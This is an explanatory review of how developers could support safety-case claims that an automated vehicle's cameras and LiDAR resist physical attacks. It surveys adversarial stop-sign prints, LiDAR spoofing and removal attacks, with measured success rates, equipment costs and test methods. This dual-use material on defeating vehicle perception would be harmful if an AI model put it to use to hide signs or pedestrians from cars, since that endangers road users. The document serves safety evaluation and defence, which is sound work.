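# Evidence for claims that vehicle perception withstands physical attacks

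## What a claim of perception resilience says and what could support it

An automated vehicle's *perception system* consists of its sensors and the software that turns their signals into a description of the road, the objects on it and the signs beside it. The vehicle steers and brakes based on this description. Cameras supply images. LiDAR emits laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distance. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures speed. A satellite-positioning receiver gives the vehicle's location.

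A *physical attack* is a deliberate change to the scene or to the signals reaching a sensor, made by someone who has no access to the vehicle's software. Examples include sticking a printed pattern on a sign, aiming a laser at a sensor and broadcasting false satellite signals. Such changes can corrupt the vehicle's description of its surroundings. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, a page by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) with text from about 2023, includes a diagram in which a small disturbance leads the recognition software to label a stop sign as a 100 km/h speed limit.

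Road tests provide stronger evidence than diagrams, which prove little. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently misled the sign recognition of a commercial car in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on a wider set of commercial systems. Some worked every time against particular functions, but overall the attacks did much worse than expected, so success against a recognition model has to be counted separately from success against a vehicle.

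A developer who wants to put such a vehicle on the road may therefore have to argue that it stays safe under attack. The evidence that could support this argument depends on what the developer claims, which in turn depends on how the vehicle gets from a sensor signal to a decision to brake.

### From the sensor to the brake

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides perception into four stages. Sensors record the surroundings. Software then filters, synchronises and calibrates the raw data. Next, algorithms detect and classify objects, track them and predict their behaviour. Finally, the system passes a list of objects, with positions, velocities and labels, to the vehicle's motion planner. For a camera, detection usually means that a neural network draws boxes on the image and gives each box a label and a confidence score.

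Tracking links detections from one frame to the next, so a pedestrian whom the detector misses once does not drop out of the list. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers and concluded that many attacks must keep working over consecutive frames, because tracking tolerates an occasional miss and filtering corrects brief faults.

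Vehicles with several kinds of sensor also use *sensor fusion*, which combines their data into one estimate of the scene. Early fusion merges the data before detection, while late fusion compares finished detections. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in a later survey also called *SoK*, describe a typical rule for late fusion. The software projects the LiDAR detector's box onto the camera image, then divides the area shared by the LiDAR and camera boxes by the total area they cover. If the result exceeds a set threshold, the software treats the boxes as one object. A false object in one sensor's data must therefore pass a comparison with another sensor's data. But attackers can also target the comparison rule, as Khan and colleagues point out. Gupta and Passerone note that in early fusion, a disturbance in one data stream can spread into the shared representation before anything has checked it.

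The planner then selects a path and a speed, and controllers turn these into steering and braking. Zhang and colleagues represent each known attack as a route through this chain, with a condition on each step. In their route for altered signs, a printed patch causes the camera to misread the sign in frame after frame. This leads to a traffic violation only in some road situations, and only if the vehicle has no map data to fall back on. A car whose map contains a stop sign may stop even if its camera cannot read the sign, but maps are unlikely to contain temporary signs.

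A LiDAR example in the same survey shows that the difficulty of fooling a sensor is a poor guide to the difficulty of changing the vehicle's behaviour. To force hard braking directly, an attacker would have to create a ghost car within about five metres, which is difficult against modern sensors. But a moving ghost at medium range may be enough, because the prediction software extends its path into a collision course and the planner brakes in response.

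### The main physical attacks

Printed patches and altered signs need the least equipment. The attacker computes a pattern that disturbs a neural network, often optimising it over many distances, angles and lighting conditions so that it still works as the car approaches. Attackers can also use light instead of print. BSI mentions traffic signs projected onto the walls of buildings, which a camera registers much like metal ones. Gupta and Passerone describe several subtler designs. In one experiment, a mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the classifier identified it as 80. Another used flickering LEDs to create stripes that appear in the camera image but are invisible to people. A third used reflective patches that are inconspicuous until headlights hit them at night.

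An attacker with a suitably timed laser can inject false LiDAR echoes that look like an obstacle, or mask the true echoes so that a real obstacle goes undetected. Radar spoofing can create, hide or shift objects in the radar's output. False satellite signals shift the vehicle's estimated position. They sometimes take over from the genuine signals gradually, to avoid a sudden jump that would reveal the attack. Zhang and colleagues consider the precision of satellite spoofing limited and note that other sensors often reduce its effect. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability an attacker needs as low for a printed patch, medium for attacks on LiDAR and medium to high for attacks on radar.

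The research behind this catalogue offers little evidence on the questions that matter most to a developer. Zhang and colleagues tabulated 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which had been evaluated against a system with sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues found that most of the 48 studies they reviewed relied on recorded data or simulation. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, complain that attack papers rarely establish whether the vehicle would have done anything dangerous. Hardly anyone has run the relevant experiments, so the literature neither shows that deployed vehicles are easy to defeat nor gives a developer grounds for reassurance.

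### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers make arguments of this kind in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) takes its definition from UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles, and describes three components. A *claim* is a statement about the system. *Evidence* is the material behind it, such as analyses, software inspections or test results. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers split a large claim into sub-claims until each one rests directly on some piece of evidence. Safety cases are also entering regulation. A United Nations forum adopted global rules for automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), and the draft required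 a safety case from manufacturers (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

Such arguments are usually inductive, meaning that true premises give grounds for the conclusion without proving it. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises would justify confidence if they were true, and sound if the premises are also true. "Nobody defeated the sign recogniser in our tests, and our testers were as capable as any real attacker, so real attackers will rarely defeat it" is valid in this sense, but its second premise may be false. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026), a paper published by the engineering society SAE, therefore proposes judging the support for each claim separately before trusting the case as a whole.

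A *resilience claim* is a statement that, under specified operating conditions, a given attacker cannot cause a given unsafe outcome more often than a stated rate. If any of these is missing, the claim is either impossible to test or too easy to meet.

A claim such as "our vehicle recognises altered stop signs" needs a *threat model*, which states the attacker's assumed knowledge, equipment, access and goal, because the claim may be true against a teenager with a marker pen and false against an engineer who owns the same car. It also needs an outcome, because "recognises" refers to a label inside the software, while the danger lies in driving through the junction. A vehicle can mislabel a sign and still stop, or label it correctly too late to stop. The claim should specify speed, light, weather and the state of the map, because each can change the result with the same sticker on the same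 sign. It also needs a rate, because without one a single failure refutes the claim and no number of successes shows that it holds. Safety engineers already use rates for ordinary hazards; Wagner and Carlan cite, from the standard ISO 21448, a maximum number of incidents per hour as one possible criterion. For stop signs, a rate per approach is more suitable than a rate per hour.

### The stop-sign claim

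A concrete claim makes kinds of evidence easier to compare. Suppose an attacker can put printed material on or near a stop sign but cannot touch the vehicle, and the developer claims that the vehicle will then fail to stop in fewer than 1 of 100 approaches.

The attacker here has no projector, laser or radio transmitter, so a test with any of those does not bear directly on the claim. The developer still has to specify what the attacker knows. Security researchers distinguish *white-box* attackers, who know the recognition model in full, *black-box* attackers, who see only how the system responds, and *grey-box* attackers, who fall somewhere in between. A cautious developer would assume at least that the attacker can buy or rent the same car and practise on it. The developer also has to specify the conditions, such as dry roads, daylight and darkness, and approach speeds up to 50 km/h.

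The "100 approaches" need the most careful definition. They must all be approaches to a sign that the attacker has prepared with the most effective material the threat model allows. If the developer counted approaches to all stop signs, nearly every one would involve an untouched sign, and a vehicle that failed at every prepared sign could still meet the target. A limit of 1 failure in 100 is also not demanding, because a printed attack stays in place and can affect every vehicle that passes. If 100 such vehicles pass the sign in a day, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing to stop, the chance that at least one fails to stop is about 63 percent.

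In a safety case, the developer might split the claim into three sub-claims. Test drives with altered signs could support the first, that the camera system recognises the sign in time despite any permitted print. An audit of the map could support the second, that the map supplies the sign when the camera system does not recognise it in time. Simulation could support the third, that the planner brakes whenever either source reports a sign. The second sub-claim fails for the road crew's temporary sign, which is not on the map, so the planner then depends on the camera system alone to detect it.

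### Why a record of random failures does not carry over

Developers usually have plenty of evidence about ordinary failures, including mileage, sensor faults, and signs that dirt or glare made unreadable, but this evidence may not support a claim about attacks. If every approach to a sign were an independent trial with the same chance of failure, 299 approaches without a failure, which many fleets could record in an afternoon, would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse at 95 percent confidence, because 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05.

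The calculation assumes that future approaches resemble the tested ones, and an attacker sets out to make them different. If 199 of 200 printed designs never work and one always does, a tester who picks a design at random for each approach faces an expected failure rate of 1 in 200, well within the claim. An attacker who tries the designs on a rented car finds the one that works and uses only that, so the failure rate at that sign is 100 percent. Both figures are correct, but only the attacker's is relevant to the claim.

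Attackers can choose when and where to attack, as well as how. Gupta and Passerone treat rain, fog and poor light as conditions that can amplify or mask an attack, and an attacker can wait for them. Zhang and colleagues describe a satellite-spoofing attack timed for moments when the positioning signal can outweigh the more reliable sensors. Researchers used it to shift a vehicle's estimated position far enough to take it off the road. The attacker's choice also undermines the usual calculation of how much a backup helps. If the camera misses 1 sign in 1,000 and the map independently lacks 1 in 1,000, both fail together once in a million approaches. But if an attacker picks a sign that is missing from the map, both fail whenever the camera does.

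Unlike random faults, attackers can also adapt. An attacker whose first sticker fails can print another, and one who learns of a defence can design around it. Curran and colleagues describe how attacks and defences develop in response to each other, using an example from LiDAR. Some defences look for the "shadow" that remains in the data after an attacker removes an object, and an attacker who knows this may try to cover the shadow with false echoes.

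Some of the ordinary evidence is still useful. A vehicle that misses 2 of 100 untouched stop signs cannot meet the claim, so the clean failure rate can refute the claim but cannot establish it. Data on normal variation can also help a tester judge how reliably a promising attack would repeat, since Zhang and colleagues found that weather, sensor noise and ignorance of the target's exact configuration all make attacks less precise.

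### Four questions to ask of the evidence

A test supports a resilience claim about a deployed car only to the extent that the tested system matches the one in the car. A study of one recognition network is weak evidence about a car that adds tracking, a map and other sensors, and cars differ widely in what they add. Gupta and Passerone count 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla, and 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units and 6 radars for Waymo's sixth-generation system. A software update can also change a car's system after testing, so Wagner and Carlan want developers to review the safety case after every safety-relevant change.

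Readers cannot interpret a result in which no attack succeeded unless the report states the attacker's knowledge, time and equipment, and whether the attacker could try again after a failure. If a tester spent two days trying stickers from old papers, the result shows only how the system handles those stickers. For a claim of resilience, it is usually better to overestimate the attacker, though white-box access is not always realistic. Zhang and colleagues, for example, doubt one attack that would need the victim's own LiDAR data.

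A claim of resilience also depends on how much of the threat the work covered. "Printed material on or near a stop sign" includes small stickers, full-size posters, reflective film and a second sign beside the first, each at many positions and under many kinds of light. No test campaign covers every combination, so the developer needs a reason to think that the untested cases are no worse than the tested ones. Published lists of attacks do not provide that reason. Khan and colleagues, for example, sort the literature into 20 attack methods but state that they do not claim the list is complete.

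Finally, the credibility of a claim depends on who did the work. A developer's own team knows the system best but has the most to lose from a bad result. Wagner and Carlan remark that regulators often receive incomplete and optimistic views of risk. Academic attackers have the opposite incentive. Curran and colleagues observe that the definition of a successful attack varies with each paper's narrative, which makes the results impossible to compare. An outside tester avoids some of these problems if the developer did not choose the attacks, limit the access or decide which results to publish.

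## What an attack success rate measures in a model and in a vehicle

The stop-sign claim is about the number of approaches on which a vehicle fails to stop. Research papers on physical attacks usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect. A trial may be one camera image, one drive past a sign or one attempt to make a vehicle cross a stop line, and most papers do not count failures to stop.

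To measure an attack's success against a model, researchers film an altered sign, run a recognition network on the video and divide the number of frames in which the attack worked by the total number of frames. To measure it against the whole recognition system, including tracking and any memory of earlier detections, they count the drives on which the system reports the wrong sign or no sign. For the vehicle, they count unsafe movements.

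In a production car, the recognition system's output is often visible only on the dashboard, and a wrong reading there may not change the car's speed. But *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) describes several production models that combine sign detection with speed control, and misreading a sign can make those cars drive at the wrong speed.

Vehicle-level rates also depend on how failure is defined. *AdROD* (2026), which tests a defence in the CARLA driving simulator, separates safe stops before the line, marginal stops on or slightly beyond it, and missed stops. A developer who counts marginal stops as successes will report fewer failures from the same runs. *RACF* (2026), which tests another defence, is stricter and counts late braking as a failure even if the vehicle eventually stops. But the patch in its attack covers at least 90 percent of the sign, so its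 results provide little evidence about small stickers.

### A 71 percent success rate and no violations

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured the gap between an attack's success against a model and its success against a vehicle. They printed full-size stop signs with three published attack patterns, filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 to 4 metres, and ran four object detectors on the videos to get a detection rate for each stretch of road. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph (about 40 to 56 km/h) and randomly deleted detections of the sign to match the measured rates. A tracker, a planner and controllers used the remaining detections to drive the car.

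The most effective attack had a model-level success rate of 71.2 percent, but none of the attacks caused a stop-sign violation in ten runs at each speed.

The 71.2 percent attack success rate is an average over nine distance bands, and most of it came from distances at which the attack made no difference. In the five bands beyond 20 metres, the detector, an old one called YOLO v2, could not find the sign even when it was untouched. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the untouched one. The miss rate for the untouched sign, averaged the same way, is about 66 percent, and the 71.2 percent is almost meaningless without that comparison.

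Attacks on newer detectors substantially reduced detection at long range but weakened as the car approached. One pattern cut YOLO v5's detection rate from 89.4 to 48.4 percent at 25 to 30 metres. At 20 to 25 metres, the detector still found the sign in 88.2 percent of frames, far enough away for the car to brake from 35 mph.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the stretch of road between the point where a detector first finds a clean sign and the last point from which the car can still stop in time. Their new pattern for YOLO v5 made the simulated car run the sign in all ten runs at 35 mph. The pattern's average model-level success rate was 62.3 percent, lower than that of the attack that had caused no violations. At 25 mph, the car could brake later, and even a further refined version caused only one violation in ten runs.

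The original YOLO v5 pattern caused violations in 0 to 50 percent of runs at 35 mph, depending on how hard the car could brake and how the tracker added and dropped objects.

### Published attacks on four commercial cars

All of those violations happened in simulation. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested published attacks on four commercial car models, in 30 combinations with three runs each. The attack had no effect in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of a car labelled C2. The average success rate was therefore 6.67 percent, compared with 51.6 percent in the papers that introduced the attacks.

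The 6.67 percent average does not describe any of the cars, and the owner of a C2 would care only about the two results of 100 percent. The 28 zeros are limited evidence of resistance, since three runs without an effect are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate as high as 63 percent.

The researchers suspect that a design they call *spatial memorization* accounts for much of the drop. Once a system with this design has recognised a sign, it keeps reporting the sign at that location even if the camera no longer recognises it. Tests found this memory in C2, C3 and C4 but not in C1. It hinders an attacker who wants to hide a sign, because a single detection cancels out all the misses before and after it, but it helps one who wants the car to report a sign that does not exist.

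But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because every attack failed on C1, which has no such memory, and both successful attacks were on a car that has it. Many of the patterns probably did not *transfer*, meaning that a pattern optimised against one network did not work against another.

### Hiding a sign and creating a false one

The study defines two system-level metrics to account for the memory. SysHA, for hiding attacks, requires the attack to keep the sign undetected throughout the approach. SysAA, for appearing attacks, requires the system to detect the false sign only once. Suppose the system has *n* chances to detect a sign and the attack succeeds at them with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. If the chances are independent, the attack succeeds on the whole approach with probability

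- hiding: *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ
- appearing: 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

A hiding attack that works 90 percent of the time at each of ten independent moments hides the sign at all ten on 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of approaches. An appearing attack that works 10 percent of the time at each moment succeeds at least once on 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, of approaches. The hiding attack's success rate on single images is nine times as high, but it succeeds on about half as many approaches.

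These results depend heavily on the number of moments, which is hard to determine. On a car travelling at 50 km/h, a camera that records 20 images a second will record 36 over 25 metres. Treating all 36 as independent would lower the hiding attack's success to about 2 percent and raise the appearing attack's to about 98 percent. But successive images show the same print in the same light from almost the same angle, so an attack that works in one image will probably work in the next.

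If the ten moments were perfectly correlated, an attack would work at all of them or none, so the hiding attack would succeed on 90 percent of approaches and the appearing attack on 10 percent. Real cases probably lie between independence and perfect correlation. Suppose the light helps the hiding attack on 80 percent of approaches, where it works 99 percent of the time at each moment, and on the rest it works 54 percent of the time. The average per moment is still 90 percent, but the attack now hides the sign on 72 percent of approaches. If the appearing attack works 1 percent of the time at each moment on 80 percent of approaches and 46 percent of the time on the rest, its success rate per approach falls from 65 percent under independence to 28 percent. A developer who assumes independence will therefore underestimate hiding attacks, which are the ones that threaten the stop-sign claim.

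The assumption also affects the simulations by Wang and colleagues, who deleted detections independently within each stretch of road. Their tracker dropped a sign only after several consecutive misses (six in one setting), and independent misses rarely form such long runs. If real misses come in clusters, the original attacks might have caused some violations after all.

An appearing attack can succeed with one detection only if the system remembers the detection and acts on it. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) dressed simulated pedestrians in a flower pattern that a driving agent's perception model tended to identify as a stop sign. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two who stood still. Two who walked along with the car, each wearing half of the pattern, stopped it in up to half of the runs, because they stayed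 in view long enough.

### A newer attack on production cars

Academic attacks may work outside the laboratory more often than the low success rate on commercial cars suggests. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher rate. Its attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or graffiti but that recognition networks classify as a chosen sign. In a survey of 121 people shown such pictures, only 21 percent thought they were looking at a real sign.

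The researchers drove two production cars past the prints on a sunny afternoon, ten times per scenario, with the print either straight ahead or off to the side. An observer in the back seat saw the false sign appear on the dashboard or central screen in 97 percent of runs.

This result is compatible with the 6.67 percent, because the two studies tested different things. On the production cars, DiffSign only had to create false signs (a 5 km/h speed limit and a warning about children crossing), a task that memory makes easier. DiffSign was also a new design, whereas the earlier study tested published attacks. One of the cars could not recognise stop signs, and Ma and colleagues report no stop-sign result for the other. They tested braking only in simulation, where a false stop sign halted the car in all ten runs and the older attacks never did.

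DiffSign's 97 percent also comes from just two cars, whose brands the researchers withhold. It is not an independent check on the earlier work, because Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote both studies and the 2023 simulations. The overlap did improve the method, since the team knew about the memory and moved the car away from the site after each run to clear it.

DiffSign appears to be the most recent published test of printed signs on production cars. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for closed-loop hardware tests, in which the vehicle's movement changes what its camera sees next, but suitable vehicles are expensive. *Beyond Crash* (2026) physically tested a different attack on a Donkey Car, a small model car with a hobbyist computer and camera.

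### What a model-level rate adds to the stop-sign claim

A high success rate against a public recognition network is weak evidence that the developer's own car will fail to stop. The attack pattern is more useful than the percentage, because the developer can print it and drive the car towards it. A few such drives can be enough to refute the claim that the car's perception withstands the attack. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100 and the runs were independent, the probability of three failures in three runs would be one in a million.

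A low attack success rate on an academic model is even weaker evidence in the developer's favour. The attack pattern may have been poor, and DiffSign shows how much a better one can change the result. The rate may also be an average that includes a high rate just before the braking point. Even a rate of 10 percent per image would be too high if the misses all fell on the same approaches, because the car would then fail to recognise the sign on one approach in ten.

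A model-level rate can support the claim if it is measured on the network used in the car and over the right stretch of road. Suppose the tracker accepts a sign after four consecutive detections, as in one of the settings that Wang and colleagues tried. Suppose also that the network misses a sign with a given print on fewer than 0.25 percent of approaches at each of the last four images before the braking point. The chance that it misses the sign in at least one of the four images is then below 1 percent, however strongly the misses are correlated, because that chance cannot exceed the sum of the four miss rates. This would support the sub-claim that the camera system recognises the sign in time, but only for that print and under the test conditions.

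## Penetration testing and red-teaming of sensors and vehicles

Driving a car past a known adversarial print shows how its camera system handles that print. A developer can hire people to attack the car to find out whether another print, or a different kind of attack, would work better.

In a *penetration test*, testers try to break a system within an agreed scope and a limited time. For the stop-sign claim, the developer might give three testers a car, a closed road and four weeks, and let them put any printed material on or near the sign. *Red-teaming* is more open, because the team gets a goal, such as making the car drive through the junction, and may use any method a realistic attacker might choose. For example, it could dazzle the camera with a laser. If this worked, it would show the developer that the stop-sign claim leaves out an effective attack, although it would not refute the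 claim.

LiDAR research shows why the open approach is useful. Most published attacks on LiDAR use lasers, and a test plan written around lasers would miss the attack in *PhantomLiDAR* (2025). The paper describes how electromagnetic interference can get into a sensor's internal circuits and make it malfunction, even after strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility.

Red teams rarely produce a success rate, because they tend to move on once an attack has worked. Penetration testers can repeat one attack often enough to estimate how often it succeeds. A developer who can afford both should probably begin with the red team and then have the penetration testers measure the success rates of the attacks it finds.

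### From threat analysis to retest

An engagement begins with a threat analysis, for which car makers can follow ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. As Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues describe the procedure, the developer defines the system, derives threat scenarios (such as "someone alters a stop sign and the car drives into the junction"), rates each scenario's impact and the feasibility of the attack, and determines a risk value for each scenario. The developer then either sets a goal for reducing the risk or decides to retain or share it. The developer records a decision to retain or share the risk as a "cybersecurity claim". Such a claim concerns a risk that the developer has decided not to reduce, so it is not a resilience claim.

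Testers are unlikely to spend time on a risk that the developer has already accepted, so a mistake in the risk analysis can remove an attack from the test plan before anyone has tried it. Altered signs are easy to leave out because the ISO/SAE (2021) standard covers electrical and electronic systems within road vehicles. A sticker on a sign is not part of such a system, although the camera that films it is.

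The developer and the testers then choose the attacks and agree on the scope, including how much the testers may know. Few real attackers would have the recognition network, but giving it to the testers helps make up for their shorter time, since they have four weeks and an attacker may have a year. With the network, they can compute in days patterns that they could otherwise find only by driving past hundreds of prints.

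Bench tests usually come next because they are cheap. The testers set up the car's camera and computer in a laboratory and place many prints in front of the camera under different lamps. They can try hundreds of variations this way, but the camera is stationary and they cannot observe a car braking. They therefore take the few most effective prints to a track and drive the complete car towards them at several speeds, with a safety driver on board.

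After the testers report their results, the developer repairs the system and the testers try again. If the developer only adds the testers' print to the network's training data, the car will probably pass a retest with the same print but may fail with a different one. The testers therefore need time to design an attack against the repaired system. They should also repeat some of the attacks that failed the first time, because the repair has changed the network and the earlier results no longer apply.

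### LiDAR sensors on the bench

Some of the most detailed public measurements of attacks on vehicle sensors concern LiDAR. Until a few years ago, researchers tested nearly all their laser attacks on one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine models, three from the same first generation as the VLP-16 and six newer ones.

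The team tested two kinds of attack. An attacker can inject an object by synchronising laser pulses with the sensor's own, so that the false echoes form a chosen shape. An attacker can remove an object with *high-frequency removal*, a method the team introduced that needs no synchronisation. The attacker's laser fires more often than the sensor does, so nearly every measurement in the targeted area picks up a false echo. This scatters a pedestrian's points to random distances, and the detector no longer finds a person in them.

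Many newer sensors fire at irregular intervals, which makes it practically impossible for an attacker to synchronise with them. At least one, the Hesai XT32, also appears to send its pulses in pairs and reject echoes with the wrong gap between the two, a feature known as *pulse fingerprinting*. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other, so any protection against attackers is a side effect.

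The team could inject a shape of its choice only into the VLP-16. High-frequency removal worked on far more sensors:

| Sensor | Generation | Points removed within the attacked angle | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | first | 78.1% | |
| VLP-32c | first | 72.2% | |
| Livox Horizon | new | 79.9% | irregular timing |
| Realsense L515 | new | 91.3% | irregular timing |
| Robosense Helios | new | 24.8% | irregular timing; about as high as the others in the centre of its view |
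| Hesai XT32 | new | 2.1% | pulse fingerprinting |
| Ouster OS1-32 | new | 43.8%, but only 28 points | the team had no laser of the right wavelength |

The OS1-32 lost only 28 points because the testers did not have a suitable laser. An attacker who had one might cause a much larger loss, so a small loss in a test report does not necessarily show that a sensor can withstand attack.

In a physical test, the removal attack hid five real cars from the detector of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, for more than ten seconds. Sato and colleagues also used their measurements to simulate injecting a fake car into sensors with irregular timing. One type of detector registered the fake car in 10 percent of cases on average when trained on data from Apollo, and in 100 percent when trained on data from nuScenes, a public dataset. A developer therefore cannot rely on a result from another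 developer's car, even if both cars have the same LiDAR and the same type of detector.

### LiDAR at driving speed

The bench results had not shown whether an attacker could keep a laser on a small sensor on a moving car. In the fastest earlier demonstration, the target moved at 5 km/h at a range of ten metres. At the security conference NDSS in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented a roadside device that finds a LiDAR by the infrared light the sensor emits and tracks it automatically from about 110 metres away (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*).

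The device was tested on a private road. A pedestrian stood two metres from the lane while a car with a LiDAR on its roof approached, making four runs at each of six speeds between 10 and 60 km/h. The device used high-frequency removal against the Livox Horizon. Against the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting, it used a new version of the attack that saves the laser's power for the moments when the sensor scans the pedestrian.

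The researchers report attack success rates and, separately, how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack. Converting the latter into miss rates makes the effect of the attack at 60 km/h easier to see:

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
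| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The Horizon result is strong. Between 20 and 40 metres, the detector never missed the pedestrian without the attack and almost always missed the pedestrian with it. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop, not counting reaction time, so a car that relied on this detector would probably have detected the pedestrian too late to stop.

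The AT128 result is much weaker than its success rates suggest. Between 20 and 30 metres, the last ten metres before the braking point, the detector missed the pedestrian in half of the scans with or without the attack, so the figures do not show that the attack made any difference there. Sato and colleagues may be right that the lower success at short range was mainly due to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the sensor's pulses, and that better equipment would help.

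Four runs is also a small sample. At ten scans a second, a common rate for LiDAR, the sensor on a car travelling at 60 km/h completes about six scans in ten metres, or about 24 in four runs. The Horizon's 96 percent may therefore mean 23 misses and one detection. A single detection may be enough to make a car brake, depending on the tracker.

A person drove the car in these runs, so the results show only what the detector missed. To test the whole chain from detection to driving, the researchers used a small experimental vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, with a VLP-32c LiDAR from 2017. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car, at a speed limited to 5 km/h to protect the equipment. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. The researchers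 do not state how often they repeated either test. The vehicle relied on LiDAR alone to detect obstacles.

The same paper undermines the best bench result. Pulse fingerprinting had limited the removal attack on the XT32 to 2.1 percent of points. In a stationary test, the new version of the attack removed 96 percent, and it hid a real car twelve metres away in 98 percent of scans over 15 seconds. The two papers appeared at the same conference one year apart, so a developer who chose the XT32 because it withstood the first attack could have relied on that evidence for about a year.

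LiDAR makers have still not solved the problem. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) ranks high-frequency removal among the most effective LiDAR attacks and describes the existing mitigations as insufficient. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used false echoes to shift a vehicle's estimated position, even in cities and indoor spaces full of landmarks where older methods often failed. It also proposes a defence that compares the position with the vehicle's motion sensors. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) extends the road tests to detecting such attacks. But Kentaro Yoshioka of Keio University co-wrote these last two papers and both studies by Sato's teams, so tests by an unconnected group would make the evidence much stronger.

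### Cars on sale

Attacks with printed signs have had mixed results on production cars. Lane markings are another target. Chen's slides from about 2022, *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Connected and Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe patterns that look like dirt on the road and mislead automatic lane centring. He reports that a real vehicle with automatic emergency braking crashed in all ten runs.

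Ten crashes in ten runs would refute almost any resilience claim about that vehicle. But the slide does not give the speed, the software version or how the attack reached the vehicle, and an assessor would need all three to know which claim the crashes refute. Chen says his group's disclosures still led more than 30 companies to start investigations.

### Rating the attacker's effort

A test result carries more weight in a safety case if the developer can also say how hard the attack is to carry out. *Attack Feasibility*, by the software company itemis, explains that ISO/SAE 21434 uses a rating of effort instead of a probability because attackers look for the easiest path and do not strike at random. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists the four levels of the rating: high feasibility for an attack that takes little effort, then medium, low and very low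 as the effort rises.

The standard allows three ways to set the rating. The most detailed uses five factors: the time needed to find the weakness and carry out the attack, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the target, the window of opportunity, and equipment. Analysts score each factor and add the scores. Modelling software from No Magic does this calculation automatically.

These factors come from ISO/IEC 18045, also available as Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). Common Criteria is an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate the security of IT products. In Common Criteria, a "high" attack potential means that the attacker needs a great deal of skill and equipment, whereas "high" feasibility in the car standard means that the attacker needs little. For some hardware, Joint Interpretation Library's *Application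 of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) adds access to samples of the device to the factors. Adding this for cars would be sensible too, since an attacker who can buy the sensor can practise on it at home.

An analyst might rate a printed pattern and the roadside laser as follows:

| Factor | Print that hides a stop sign | Laser that hides a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
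| Time | weeks to design, minutes to put up | months to build and adjust |
| Expertise | one person who knows machine learning | specialists in optics, electronics and software |
| Knowledge of the target | public information and a rented car | wavelength and height of the sensor; for some models, also its scan timing |
| Opportunity | almost unlimited, and nobody has to stay | a straight, flat road and a few seconds per car |
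| Equipment | printer and ladder | self-built device and laboratory instruments |
| Feasibility | high | low to medium |

The equipment rating for the laser is open to dispute. Ansys' *Risk Graph*, part of a software manual, describes "bespoke" equipment as not readily available to the public, perhaps because it must be specially made or is very expensive. The assembled roadside device fits this description, although its parts are all on general sale. The parts cost about $2,300, and the team also used instruments and a laptop worth about $11,400. Cheaper substitutes could replace the most expensive instrument.

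The print is rated "high" on the assumption that a competent person can find a pattern that works on this particular car within weeks. Many attempts on commercial cars have failed, so this assumption may not hold. If the testers find no such pattern in their four weeks, the developer has a reason to lower the rating.

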